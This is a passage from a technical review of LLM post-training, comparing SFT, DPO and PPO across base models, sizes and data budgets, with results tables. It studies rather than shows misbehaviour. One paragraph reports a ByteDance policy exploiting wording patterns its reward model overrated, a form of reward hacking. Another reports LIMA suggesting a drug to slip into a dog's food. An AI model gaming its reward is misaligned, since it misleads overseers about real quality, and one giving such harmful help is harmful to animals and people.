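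In log-odds, the smallest OLMo 2 model (1B) had one of the larger gains from DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Its win rate rose from 2.4% to 9.5%, a gain of 1.45 units, while the other six models gained between 0.8 and 1.6. Its gain seems the smallest in percentage points mostly because it started so low. OpenAI's labellers preferred InstructGPT to its SFT model by about one unit. The judges, prompts and opponents differ too much for a close comparison, but the preference stage has helped these newer base models roughly as much as it helped GPT-3.

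The table leaves out the base models, so it can't show how much SFT contributed. Chance also accounts for some of the smaller numbers. When Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT on Llama 3.1 70B with three random seeds, the average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, a spread nearly as wide as the gain from DPO at that size. With five seeds at 8B, the average stayed within 0.3 points. Changes of a point or less in a large model's average therefore mean little, but a gain on MATH that recurs on seven models is unlikely to be due to chance.

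Lambert says the recipe worked on Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and SmolLM. On SmolLM2, however, it worked only through the DPO stage, because Alrashed lacked the resources to search for good RLVR settings.

A recipe can transfer badly for at least three reasons: the new base model may have learned less about the task, the training settings may suit the old base model better, or the preference data may contain answers unlike any the new model would generate. The move from Llama 3.1 to OLMo 2 changed the base model, the settings and the preference data at once, so its success doesn't show how much each one matters. Separating their effects fully would take eight runs, one for each combination of two base models, two groups of settings and two sets of preference pairs. The available experiments mostly vary one factor at a time.

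### Settings chosen for another model

Alrashed trained two versions of SmolTulu from the same base model on the same data, so comparing them isolates the effect of the training settings. One used a learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used in each update) fairly close to those of Tülu 3. The other used a learning rate 29 times as high and a quarter of the batch size.

| SmolLM2 1.7B | IFEval after SFT | IFEval after DPO | GSM8K after SFT | GSM8K after DPO | ARC after SFT | ARC after DPO |
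|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious settings | 47.8 | 56.6 | 42.8 | 44.7 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| Aggressive settings | 61.0 | 67.7 | 49.0 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 51.5 |

After SFT, IFEval scores differed by 13 points between the cautious and aggressive settings, more than DPO added in either version. With the aggressive settings, Tülu 3 beats Hugging Face's own instruction-tuned SmolLM2, which scores 56.7 on the same test, by 11 points. Someone who had tried only the cautious settings would have concluded that Tülu 3 made the base model no better at following instructions than Hugging Face's tuning did.

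The SmolTulu version trained with smaller updates scored more than five points higher on ARC, a set of school science questions, after DPO. *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (2024), a guide to SFT for small models, reports that a lower learning rate matched or beat higher ones at every batch size tried, from 128 to 7,680, on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The choice of tests explains part of the conflict with Alrashed's results, because the SmolTulu version with smaller updates also did better on a harder version of MMLU. Still, the conflict means there is no simple rule that small models need larger updates, and Alrashed warns that his findings may hold only for SmolLM2.

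OLMo 2 needed higher learning rates too, even at sizes close to Llama's. The 7B model used four times the learning rate of Llama 3.1 8B for SFT and twice the rate for DPO. The 32B model's DPO rate was ten times that of Llama 3.1 70B. After the first round of RLVR, the 13B model scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development version. The developers responded by adding a second round on GSM8K problems and a third on MATH problems, so the RLVR gains for that model in the table come from three rounds.

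The SFT data needed less adjustment than the settings. The OLMo 2 team was not aiming for a multilingual model, so it tried removing the non-English examples from Tülu 3's SFT mixture. The average score fell by about half a point, so the team put them back.

Lambert and colleagues could do little tuning for the 405B Llama model. They lowered the learning rate and used only MATH problems in RLVR, the last stage. They dropped GSM8K problems because the model had already nearly mastered them, and instruction-following problems because these had helped little in early runs. Just 25 updates raised the model's MATH score by more than five points, though part of that gain only made up for the 3.5 points lost during DPO, the stage before.

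PPO against a learned reward has been harder to transfer between base models. In a 2024 newsletter post, Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, Lambert wrote that his group had made PPO work on Llama 2 13B, where it scored 1.2 points higher on average than DPO with the same data. Early attempts on other base models had not gone as well.

The results in *Tülu 3* fit that account, though they don't show a problem specific to PPO. Lambert and colleagues started from an early SFT model that averaged 55.7. PPO with settings from their previous work scored 54.5 and 55.5, and ordinary DPO with settings from earlier work scored 55.2, so neither improved on the SFT model. A variant of DPO that corrects for answer length scored between 46.8 and 57.3, depending on its settings. Cutting its training from three passes over the data to one alone raised the score from 53.4 to 57.3.

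Later in the project they tried PPO again, with a new preference dataset, a lower learning rate and a search over the strength of the KL penalty. This time it came close to DPO, so PPO can work on these models. But because the data and the settings changed together, the second attempt does not show which had caused the weaker first result. They had not tuned the reward model, and they suspected that more tuning would improve PPO further.

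### What the base model already knows

Lambert and colleagues also trained different base models on the same SFT data. After SFT, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on MATH and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4. DPO and RLVR raised Llama's score to 43.7, still below Qwen's score after SFT alone. For competition mathematics, changing the base model therefore improved the score more than adding two training stages. On GSM8K, Llama was only three points behind Qwen after SFT, and the later stages raised its score above Qwen's SFT score.

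A narrower comparison supports this. Qwen 2.5 Math 7B is the same size as Qwen 2.5 7B but had extra pretraining on mathematics. After SFT on the same data, it scored seven points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B on both tests. The scores were measured only after SFT, so they show that a base model's advantage persists after SFT, but not whether SFT improves a strong base model as much as a weak one.

Public base models usually differ in many ways at once. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, avoided this by pretraining two versions of one 2-billion-parameter model. Both versions trained on the same first 439 billion tokens, then on about 960 billion more from the same pool. For one version, they shuffled the later text and gradually lowered the learning rate. For the other, they ordered the later text from lower to higher quality, held the learning rate steady near the end and averaged the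 last six saved copies of the model. They then gave both versions identical SFT, with the same examples in the same order, and repeated each comparison three times.

| SFT data | Test | Shuffled pretraining | Ordered and averaged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly school arithmetic | GSM8K | 66.9 | 68.7 | +1.8 |
| Mathematics and code | GSM8K | 74.1 | 76.1 | +2.0 |
| Selection from Tülu 3's mixture | Average of 15 tests | 54.0 | 55.1 | +1.2 |
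| Selection from Tülu 3's mixture | IFEval | 41.7 | 43.1 | +1.4 |

Luo and colleagues included the mathematics and code run, which had 14 times as many updates as the arithmetic run, to see whether more SFT would remove the difference. The difference remained, and the ordered version did better in all six paired mathematics comparisons.

However, the gaps are small and uneven. After SFT on the Tülu 3 selection, the ordered version led by 7.3 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, and trailed by 4.6 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It also fell slightly behind on GSM8K, where it had led after the other two kinds of SFT. Which of a base model's advantages survive seems to depend on which skills the SFT data trains.

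Identical settings do not completely rule out the previous explanation either. The two versions ended pretraining at different learning rates, and the same SFT learning rate may have suited one better. Luo and colleagues also stopped at SFT, so they did not test whether preference training would narrow the gap.

In the Pythia experiment, Huang and colleagues took summaries written by the trained 1B models and checked which token the base model would have chosen at each point. Most tokens were the base model's first choice. The trained models differed mainly in how they opened a summary and in stopping when they had finished. Huang and colleagues tentatively conclude that most of the ability to summarise came from pretraining.

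### Preference data from another model

If other models wrote both answers in a preference pair, the pair may reveal little about the mistakes the new policy makes. This should matter more for DPO than for PPO, because PPO uses the comparisons only to train the reward model. The Pythia reward models learned from summary comparisons that OpenAI had collected with its own models, and PPO still worked at the two larger sizes.

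Lambert and colleagues tested the effect on DPO directly. Theirs is the only experiment described here that isolates the source of the preference data, because they kept the base model and prompts the same and changed only which models generated the answers. Training on pairs with one answer from the SFT model gave a better average score than training on pairs generated entirely by other models.

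Preference pairs built for one model can still help another. Alrashed reused the Llama 3.1 8B preference mixture unchanged to train SmolLM2 with DPO, which improved SmolLM2's scores on IFEval and GSM8K. One reason may be that little of the mixture was specific to Llama. Of its 271,409 pairs, Lambert and colleagues list only 19,444 as containing answers from their own SFT model.

For OLMo 2, the Allen Institute took the more expensive route of collecting new answers from development versions of the 7B and 13B models. It made a separate dataset of about 370,000 prompts for each model and had GPT-4o rate the answers. Neither project compared new preference pairs with borrowed ones on the same base model, so how borrowing affects the performance of OLMo 2 or SmolLM2 is unknown.

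The quality of the borrowed answers may matter as well as their source. UltraFeedback is a public preference dataset that many open recipes have used. Replacing it with Tülu 3's own mixture improved the 8B model by 1.8 points and the 70B model by 3.3. Lambert and colleagues suspect that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than the one they were training. If they are right, a preference dataset can become outdated as base models improve, even if its labels are correct.

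## How do the gains change with model size and the amount of data?

Preference training has helped large models about as much as small ones when people judged the answers, and it did less damage to the large models' other abilities. On tests with correct answers, the gain shrinks with model size in some experiments and grows in others. More data usually improves a reward model, but training the policy on more prompts often adds little.

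### Anthropic's seven model sizes

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained seven models across an unusually wide range of sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. Instead of human demonstrations, they used context distillation, in which each model learned to imitate the answers it gave when its prompt contained sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Crowdworkers then chatted with the models, mostly 52B versions, and chose between two replies at each turn. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on about 140,000 of these choices and then trained the policies with PPO.

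Bai and colleagues found that the gain from RLHF was roughly the same at every model size. They converted crowdworkers' choices between models into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. When plotted against model size, the scores before and after RLHF formed two roughly parallel lines.

A similar regularity appeared during training. When every policy trained against a 52B reward model, its reward rose roughly in line with the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy:

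$$r \approx r_0 + b\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the policy's starting reward and $b$ is a slope that was about the same for every model size. Doubling the gain therefore took four times the KL divergence at any size. Bai and colleagues explain this square-root relationship by noting that, for small changes to a policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change while the reward grows in proportion to it. They conjecture that, if the slopes really are equal, a developer could measure the slope on a small model and use it to predict how much a larger one would gain.

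The small policies did well only with a large reward model. When Bai and colleagues matched the reward model's size to the policy's, the small policies eventually scored poorly on the 52B reward model. The two failed 1B Pythia runs fit this pattern, since their reward model was also 1B.

The alignment tax did change with model size. On seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion, RLHF lowered the small models' average accuracy but raised that of the 13B and 52B models when the prompt contained no worked examples. With examples, the large models did about as well as they had before RLHF. In models that Anthropic had already fine-tuned on Python code, RLHF likewise made the small ones worse at programming and the large ones better, although the crowdworkers' conversations contained hardly any code. But putting a few code examples in the 52B code model's prompt helped slightly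 more than RLHF did, so RLHF probably drew out an ability the model already had.

The small models' losses may not be due to size alone. Nearly all the feedback was on answers from 52B models, which differ from those a small model writes, and Bai and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the losses. Large models can also lose abilities. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model lost a third of its SQuAD score after PPO without pretraining text, and Anthropic's seven benchmarks included no comparable reading test.

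### Smaller gains on reasoning tests

Hou, Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI found in *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) that larger models gained less from RLHF. They trained policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters with the same reward model and training method, then averaged the results on MATH, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. With a 32B reward model, the average gain over the SFT model fell from 4.4 points for the 9B policy to 1.9 points for the 200B policy.

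Little of this drop is explained by percentage gains shrinking near 100%. The 9B model rose 4.4 points from an average of 32.3%, a gain of about 0.2 in log-odds. For the same log-odds gain to add only 1.9 points, the 200B model would have had to start at about 88%, far above what ordinary chat models scored on GPQA or LiveCodeBench in 2024.

The fixed reward model is a more promising explanation. Anthropic's 52B reward model was at least as large as every policy it trained, whereas Hou and colleagues' 32B reward model was much smaller than their largest policy. A small reward model may be unable to distinguish a stronger model's right answers from its wrong ones. But the gain also shrank with policy size when Hou and colleagues used a 200B reward model, so the size mismatch cannot be the whole explanation.

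A large reward model can still misjudge which answers are correct, and Hou and colleagues suspect that such errors limit RLHF. A result from agents that use tools over many steps supports this suspicion. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 7B model learned faster than 1.5B and 3B models, reached a higher success rate and widened its lead as training continued. This happened under all four reward designs, including one based only on task success. However, the 7B model was smaller than Hou and colleagues' smallest model, and the tasks were different.

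Perhaps the large policies had already learned most of what they could learn from RLHF. But a stronger starting model can also gain more from reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised MATH scores by no more at 4B than at 1B when both models had trained on the same 50 billion tokens. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-rich text to the 1B model's pretraining made the gain much larger. The share of training problems that a model solved in at least one of several attempts also predicted the gain. This makes sense, because reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer that the policy sometimes produces.

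The Tülu 3 results also conflict, since DPO's average gain fell with size on Llama 3.1 but rose with size on OLMo 2. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that in reinforcement learning on mathematics, larger models learned more from the same data and compute, but this advantage levelled off as size increased.

The difference in tasks therefore seems the most likely reason that Anthropic's result conflicts with that of Hou and colleagues. Crowdworkers can prefer an answer for its tone, completeness or clarity, and a model of any size can improve in these ways. A higher score on MATH requires more correct answers, so the gain depends on whether the reward model scores them above wrong ones and how often the policy already produces them. An experiment that tested both kinds of task on the same policies while varying the reward model would settle the matter,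 but no one has run one yet.

### More samples and more prompts

Hou and colleagues also kept the policy at 9B and scaled up other parts of the training. They had PPO sample 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers to each prompt and used reward models of two sizes. They enlarged the batches in proportion to the number of samples, so the number of updates stayed the same while the compute grew. The table shows some of the results, and the average also includes GPQA, LiveCodeBench and GSM8K.

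| 9B policy | MATH | MMLU | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 48.2 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| PPO, 9B reward model, 4 samples | 51.4 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| PPO, 9B reward model, 16 samples | 52.8 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| PPO, 32B reward model, 4 samples | 53.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| PPO, 32B reward model, 16 samples | 53.3 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

With four samples, replacing the 9B reward model with the 32B one raised the average by 1.2 points. Increasing the samples from four to 16 then added only 0.1. Most of the benefit of extra samples came between one and four. When Hou and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of N answers, scores rose considerably more than after PPO with N samples, so PPO achieved only part of the improvement that the reward model made possible.

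Settings that raised MATH scores made the model worse at open-ended chat. Hou and colleagues measured chat with AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark of how well models serve users, leaving out its reasoning questions. Scores dropped significantly when PPO sampled 16 answers per prompt, and were clearly higher with the smaller reward model. The researchers suggest that the larger reward model had fitted noise in the preference labels.

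Using more prompts helped even less. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts and tracked the scores during PPO training. The reward rose steadily, but MATH and LiveCodeBench scores climbed quickly at first and then almost stopped rising. This is an early sign of the gap between reward and quality that over-optimisation widens.

The reward model made better use of extra data. In a separate test on mathematics, Hou and colleagues varied the number of questions in its training set and the number of solutions to each question. They could get 55,000 examples, for instance, from all 11,000 questions with five solutions each, or from an eighth of the questions with 40 solutions each. For the same total number of examples, the reward model was better at picking correct answers when it had seen more questions. Its performance rose almost linearly as they added questions. Bai and colleagues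 had also found that reward model accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the data grew by the same factor. Hou and colleagues therefore advise collecting as many varied prompts as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of good ones for the policy.

### When new prompts make training worse

Adding prompts does not always improve a model. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) added five million prompts on mathematics, programming, creative writing and other subjects to an original million, but their 25B model's average score stayed at 37.7. During the larger run, performance peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined.

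Their main reward model compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For reasoning problems, the reference was a known correct solution. For other prompts, it was the best of several answers from the SFT model, as chosen by a second reward model. The policy's answers scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts, which should have meant they were better than the references, but the researchers read them and found that many were worse. The policy had learned patterns of wording that the reward model overrated, and the answers that used these patterns most tended to get the highest scores.

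Shen and colleagues then adjusted the scores for differences between subjects and kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, about 500,000. These prompts were harder for the policy and gave it fewer chances to exploit the reward model. Adding them to the original million improved the results. Adding the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% instead produced a noticeably worse model than adding 10%.

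They also changed the order of training so that programming and mathematics came first. Together, the two changes raised the average score by 1.1 points at both 25B and 150B, compared with PPO on the original prompts. On a harder set of tests the gains were 1.2 and 1.4 points, and prompt selection alone accounted for 1.1 of the 1.4. Human evaluators also scored the new 150B model higher overall, at 67.6 against 64.4. These figures show that better prompts helped a large model as much as a small one, but not how much PPO itself helped at either size, because every comparison was with another PPO model.

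How long a policy kept improving during training depended on how reliable its reward was. On tasks where a program checked the answer, scores improved throughout the run. When the reward model compared responses with a known correct solution, scores improved until about step 2,800. When it could compare them only with a chosen SFT answer, scores began to fall after about step 2,100. Hou and colleagues' early plateau may have had a similar cause, since they also used a learned reward.

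Extra training can sometimes reuse the same prompts. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the total amount of training on mathematics mattered more than the number of different problems, and repeating problems a moderate number of times worked well when few were available.

### Dividing a labelling budget

A developer who can afford only a limited number of labels has to decide how to split them between demonstrations and preference pairs. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) studied this choice with more than 1,000 training runs. The runs used budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples, with 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget going to SFT and the rest to preference pairs.

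They trained and tested models on four skills separately: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school arithmetic problems. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and further runs used versions as small as 1B. They trained on the preference pairs with DPO and repeated part of the work with KTO, a related method.

With fewer than about 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on SFT worked best. With larger budgets, dividing the money between SFT and preference pairs did better, often with most of it going to the pairs. But in mathematics, even the best division improved only modestly on SFT alone.

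How a data budget is divided between SFT and preference pairs could matter more than its size. On summaries, helpfulness and arithmetic, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. The table shows what each budget contains and two estimates of its cost. The first uses Raghavendra and colleagues' costs for GPT-4o labels, $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference pair. The second uses published estimates for human labellers, $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per pair.

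| | 5,000 examples, 25% SFT | 20,000 examples, 75% SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1,250 | 15,000 |
| Preference pairs | 3,750 | 5,000 |
| Cost with GPT-4o labels | $7 | $40 |
| Cost with human labels | about $3,100–3,800 | about $10,900–18,400 |

The larger budget includes more demonstrations and more preference pairs, so a shortage of pairs can't explain why it did no better. Either the model had almost nothing left to learn from the additional 13,750 demonstrations and 1,250 pairs, or the heavy SFT made it respond less to DPO. The comparison shows that most of the money spent on demonstrations was wasted, but it doesn't prove that a preference pair is worth more than a demonstration.

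Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the price of a demonstration, from ten times that of a preference pair to a fifth of it. At most of these prices, it was best to move money into preference pairs after some initial SFT. Spending mainly on SFT made sense only for small budgets or when demonstrations were much cheaper than pairs.

OpenAI divided the labelling work for InstructGPT in a similar way to the split that did well here, with demonstrations making up 28% of the labelled prompts. The match is only approximate, since ranking up to nine answers takes more work than choosing between two.

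These results may not carry over to InstructGPT's method. PPO might get more from each preference label than DPO does, because its reward model can score any number of new answers. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Raghavendra and colleagues also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training all the weights might change the best division.

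### How much SFT preference training needs

Skipping SFT was usually a mistake. When Raghavendra and colleagues applied DPO directly to base models, the smaller ones improved little or not at all. The larger ones eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, but improved only modestly at arithmetic.

Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO solved most of the problem with using DPO alone, and raised performance on GSM8K by 15–20%. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 10,000 arithmetic examples, of which 1,000, 100 or none were demonstrations. In a sample of 50 answers from each model, the base model often replied with a single word or number, even when instructed to give a solution in steps. After DPO alone, it showed some steps but didn't follow the required format. With SFT on 1,000 demonstrations before DPO, it followed the format and got many more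 answers right.

DPO's reference model may explain why so little SFT was enough. DPO penalises the policy for moving far from the reference model, which without SFT was a base model that rarely wrote out its reasoning. After a little SFT, the reference model already reasoned in steps, so DPO could improve those steps. Weakening the penalty raised the arithmetic scores of models that had skipped SFT, but only slightly.

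A more extreme failure occurred in *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026), which trained models to call software tools from records of an expert's actions. At each step in a record, the method samples an action from the model. If it differs from the expert's, the two actions form a preference pair. After SFT and this preference training, Qwen3.5-2B scored 90.9% on a tool-use benchmark and Gemma3-4B scored 76.5%. Without SFT, both scored 0.0% because the program that reads the tool calls rejected every one.

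This zero reflects the model's formatting more than its judgement, since a model that chooses the right tool still fails if the program can't read its request. The untrained 2B model scored 45.2%, so it probably had some grasp of the format, which preference training without the initial SFT seems to have ruined. Keeping an SFT term in the loss throughout preference training also helped. Without it, the two models scored 72.5% and 62.5%.

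Human demonstrations are not always necessary. Bai and colleagues used none, because context distillation had already taught their models to answer like an assistant. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to a base model without supervised examples of reasoning. Preference training seems to require a starting model that already gives answers in roughly the right form, and a small amount of SFT reliably provides one.

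### Does the more useful stage change with size?

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *TriPhysBench* that SFT contributed more to their smaller models and DPO more to their largest. They trained three Qwen models on 300 physics questions about videos, such as how fast a wheel would spin after falling, and tested them on 110 others. The models used web search and a calculator program to answer. The overall score, out of 100, combines the accuracy of the answer with the quality of the written solution.

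| Starting model | Overall score before training | Change after SFT | Further change after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 51.3 | +4.9 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.7 | +4.9 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54.9 | +0.8 | +6.4 |

SFT left the 27B model's accuracy unchanged at 49.4%, but DPO raised it to 58.2%. SFT may not have helped because most of its examples were the model's own successful solutions, which made this stage closer to rejection sampling than to learning from human demonstrations. A strong model may have little to learn from copying answers it can already produce. DPO also trained it on which of its own attempts had failed.

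However, the evidence that the gains change with model size is weak. With only 110 questions, the standard error of an accuracy score is about 4.8 percentage points, as large as most of the gains in the table. Sun and colleagues used LoRA throughout and did not repeat the training runs. The 27B model also comes from a later release than the other two, so its different behaviour may not be due to its size.

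Chen and Yuille's results at three sizes suggest that the difficulty of the task matters more than model size. To keep the comparison fair, the SFT models and the preference-trained models had both learned from the same expert actions written in several formats. On the tool-use benchmark, preference training added 7.5 points at 2B and 9.3 at 4B but only 1.9 at 9B, where SFT alone had reached 92.2%. On τ-bench, a harder test in which the agent serves a simulated shop customer, it added 13.1 points at 2B, 12.0 at 4B and 17.6 at 9B. The 9B model had scored only 23.8% on τ-bench after SFT, so it had far more room to improve.

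## How much can supervised fine-tuning achieve alone?

SFT alone can turn a strong base model into a good conversational assistant, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. When the example answers come from a much stronger model, SFT can match a pipeline that adds preference training. But small amounts of SFT improve the style of answers far more than their accuracy, and judges often fail to notice that accuracy has lagged behind.

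### LIMA: 1,000 examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a base model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is right, SFT on a small set of good examples should be enough.

To test this, they fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, without preference data or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit story-writing forum, wrote 200 themselves in a uniform, helpful tone, and adapted 50 from a collection of language tasks. Like OpenAI, they found that loss on held-out text predicted answer quality poorly, so they picked the final model by hand, using 50 other prompts.

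Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better on 65% of prompts against text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than the same base model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 AI-written examples.

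These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, and only the Alpaca comparison uses the same base model. So SFT on a strong base model could compete with a finished RLHF product, but the experiment doesn't show how much RLHF would have added to LIMA. Most of the test prompts also came from colleagues of the people who wrote training prompts, and Zhou et al. acknowledge that the two groups had been in close contact.

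Further tests on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with ChatGPT grading helpfulness from 1 to 6, suggested that the quality and variety of the examples mattered more than their number. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the grade by half a point. Varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. But using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples made no difference. This fits OpenAI's finding that the large FLAN and T0 datasets worked less well than a smaller set of more suitable examples.

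A few examples could also teach a specific skill. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no conversations with several turns, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in live chats. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 such conversations to the training data, it failed on one of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%.

The model was weaker on safety. Only 13 of its training examples demonstrated declining a harmful request. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into a barking dog's food, the model suggested a drug. Zhou and colleagues also warn that an unlucky sample during generation or a hostile prompt can easily lead to a weak answer.

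### URIAL: a prompt and no training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, did not change the base model's weights. They first measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. At each point in an answer from Llama 2 Chat, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. That token ranked first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most were largely stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or belonged to warnings and refusals.

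This probably understates what training does. The base model predicts each word from the chat model's earlier words, so it only has to continue an answer that the chat model has started well. A single token can also determine the rest of the answer, as the first word of a refusal does.

Lin and colleagues then wrote URIAL, a prompt of about 1,000 tokens with general rules for an assistant and three sample exchanges in a friendly, structured style. One of them is a polite refusal. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary prompts, and ChatGPT scored those to 200 harmful ones. The table gives the average scores out of 5.

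| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The two stronger base models scored higher with the URIAL prompt than the versions their developers had tuned. People who compared 100 pairs of answers called 71% of the Mistral pairs and 75% of the Llama 2 70B pairs ties. In the remaining pairs, they preferred URIAL about twice as often as the tuned model. Lin and colleagues still think that coding, mathematics and agents may need training.

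The result did not extend well to other models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, where an AI judge scores a model's first answer and its reply to a follow-up request, each out of 10.

| Base model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
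| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL's first answers outscored the tuned version's only for Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, the two models on which Lin and colleagues had reported a win. On Llama 3 and GPT-4 it fell well behind, especially on follow-ups. This may be partly because none of its sample exchanges has a second turn. Adding second turns raised the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44, but the tuned version scored 7.73.

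Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success came from how it picked tokens. It always took the most likely token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, against 7.00 with the full prompt. With more random sampling, the base model got much worse while the tuned model hardly changed. So one benefit of training is that the model answers well under almost any settings.

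Many of the tuned models in these tables had also been through preference training, so the gap between them and URIAL isn't due to SFT alone. A fairer test uses the same examples for prompting and for SFT. When Zhao and colleagues did this with high-quality data, the two methods produced about equally good first answers, but SFT was clearly better on follow-ups.

### Style improves before accuracy

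Conversation is a lenient test of the superficial alignment hypothesis, because a judge may reward a confident, well-organised answer without checking it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed how misleading such judgments can be. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

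However, training on the conversations lowered LLaMA 13B's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. Programming and general-knowledge scores did not improve either. Adding more conversations did not help, but using a larger base model did.

The models had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the best-trained model 81% of the time. A second sample from ChatGPT used one 83% of the time. Some of the models' answers had the right structure and tone but were wrong in almost every sentence, and crowdworkers without expertise could easily miss the errors.

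SFT can still improve accuracy on a task that its examples cover. Gudibande and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on about 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, and the model's score on that benchmark rose to 27. Copying this narrow skill was much easier than copying ChatGPT's general ability.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, separated style from accuracy more directly. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 arithmetic problems from GSM8K. They tested both on new GSM8K problems and used GPT-4o to judge which answers were better.

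| Llama 3 8B trained on | Correct answers | Wins according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA's examples | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| Arithmetic problems | 46.5% | 0.24% |

GPT-4o, the judge, must have preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of the problems. The arithmetic model was right and the LIMA model wrong on at least 31.8% of them, yet the LIMA model won all but 15.6%. LIMA's own headline results also came from judges comparing open-ended answers, so they can't be taken as evidence about reasoning.

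Models also needed more data to learn reasoning than style. After 100 examples, formatting errors had nearly stopped falling, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500. Across mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step questions, accuracy followed a power law, so each doubling of the examples multiplied it by a roughly constant factor. This contradicts the claim that a model can benefit from only a few examples. LIMA's helpfulness grades probably plateaued because the model's style had stopped improving.

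Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. They froze all but the last layer of a Llama 2 base model, then trained that layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, to imitate Llama 2 Chat. The new layer could change which words the model chose but not how the earlier layers processed the text.

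| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | TruthfulQA, true and informative | Harm score on AdvBench (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 3.84 |
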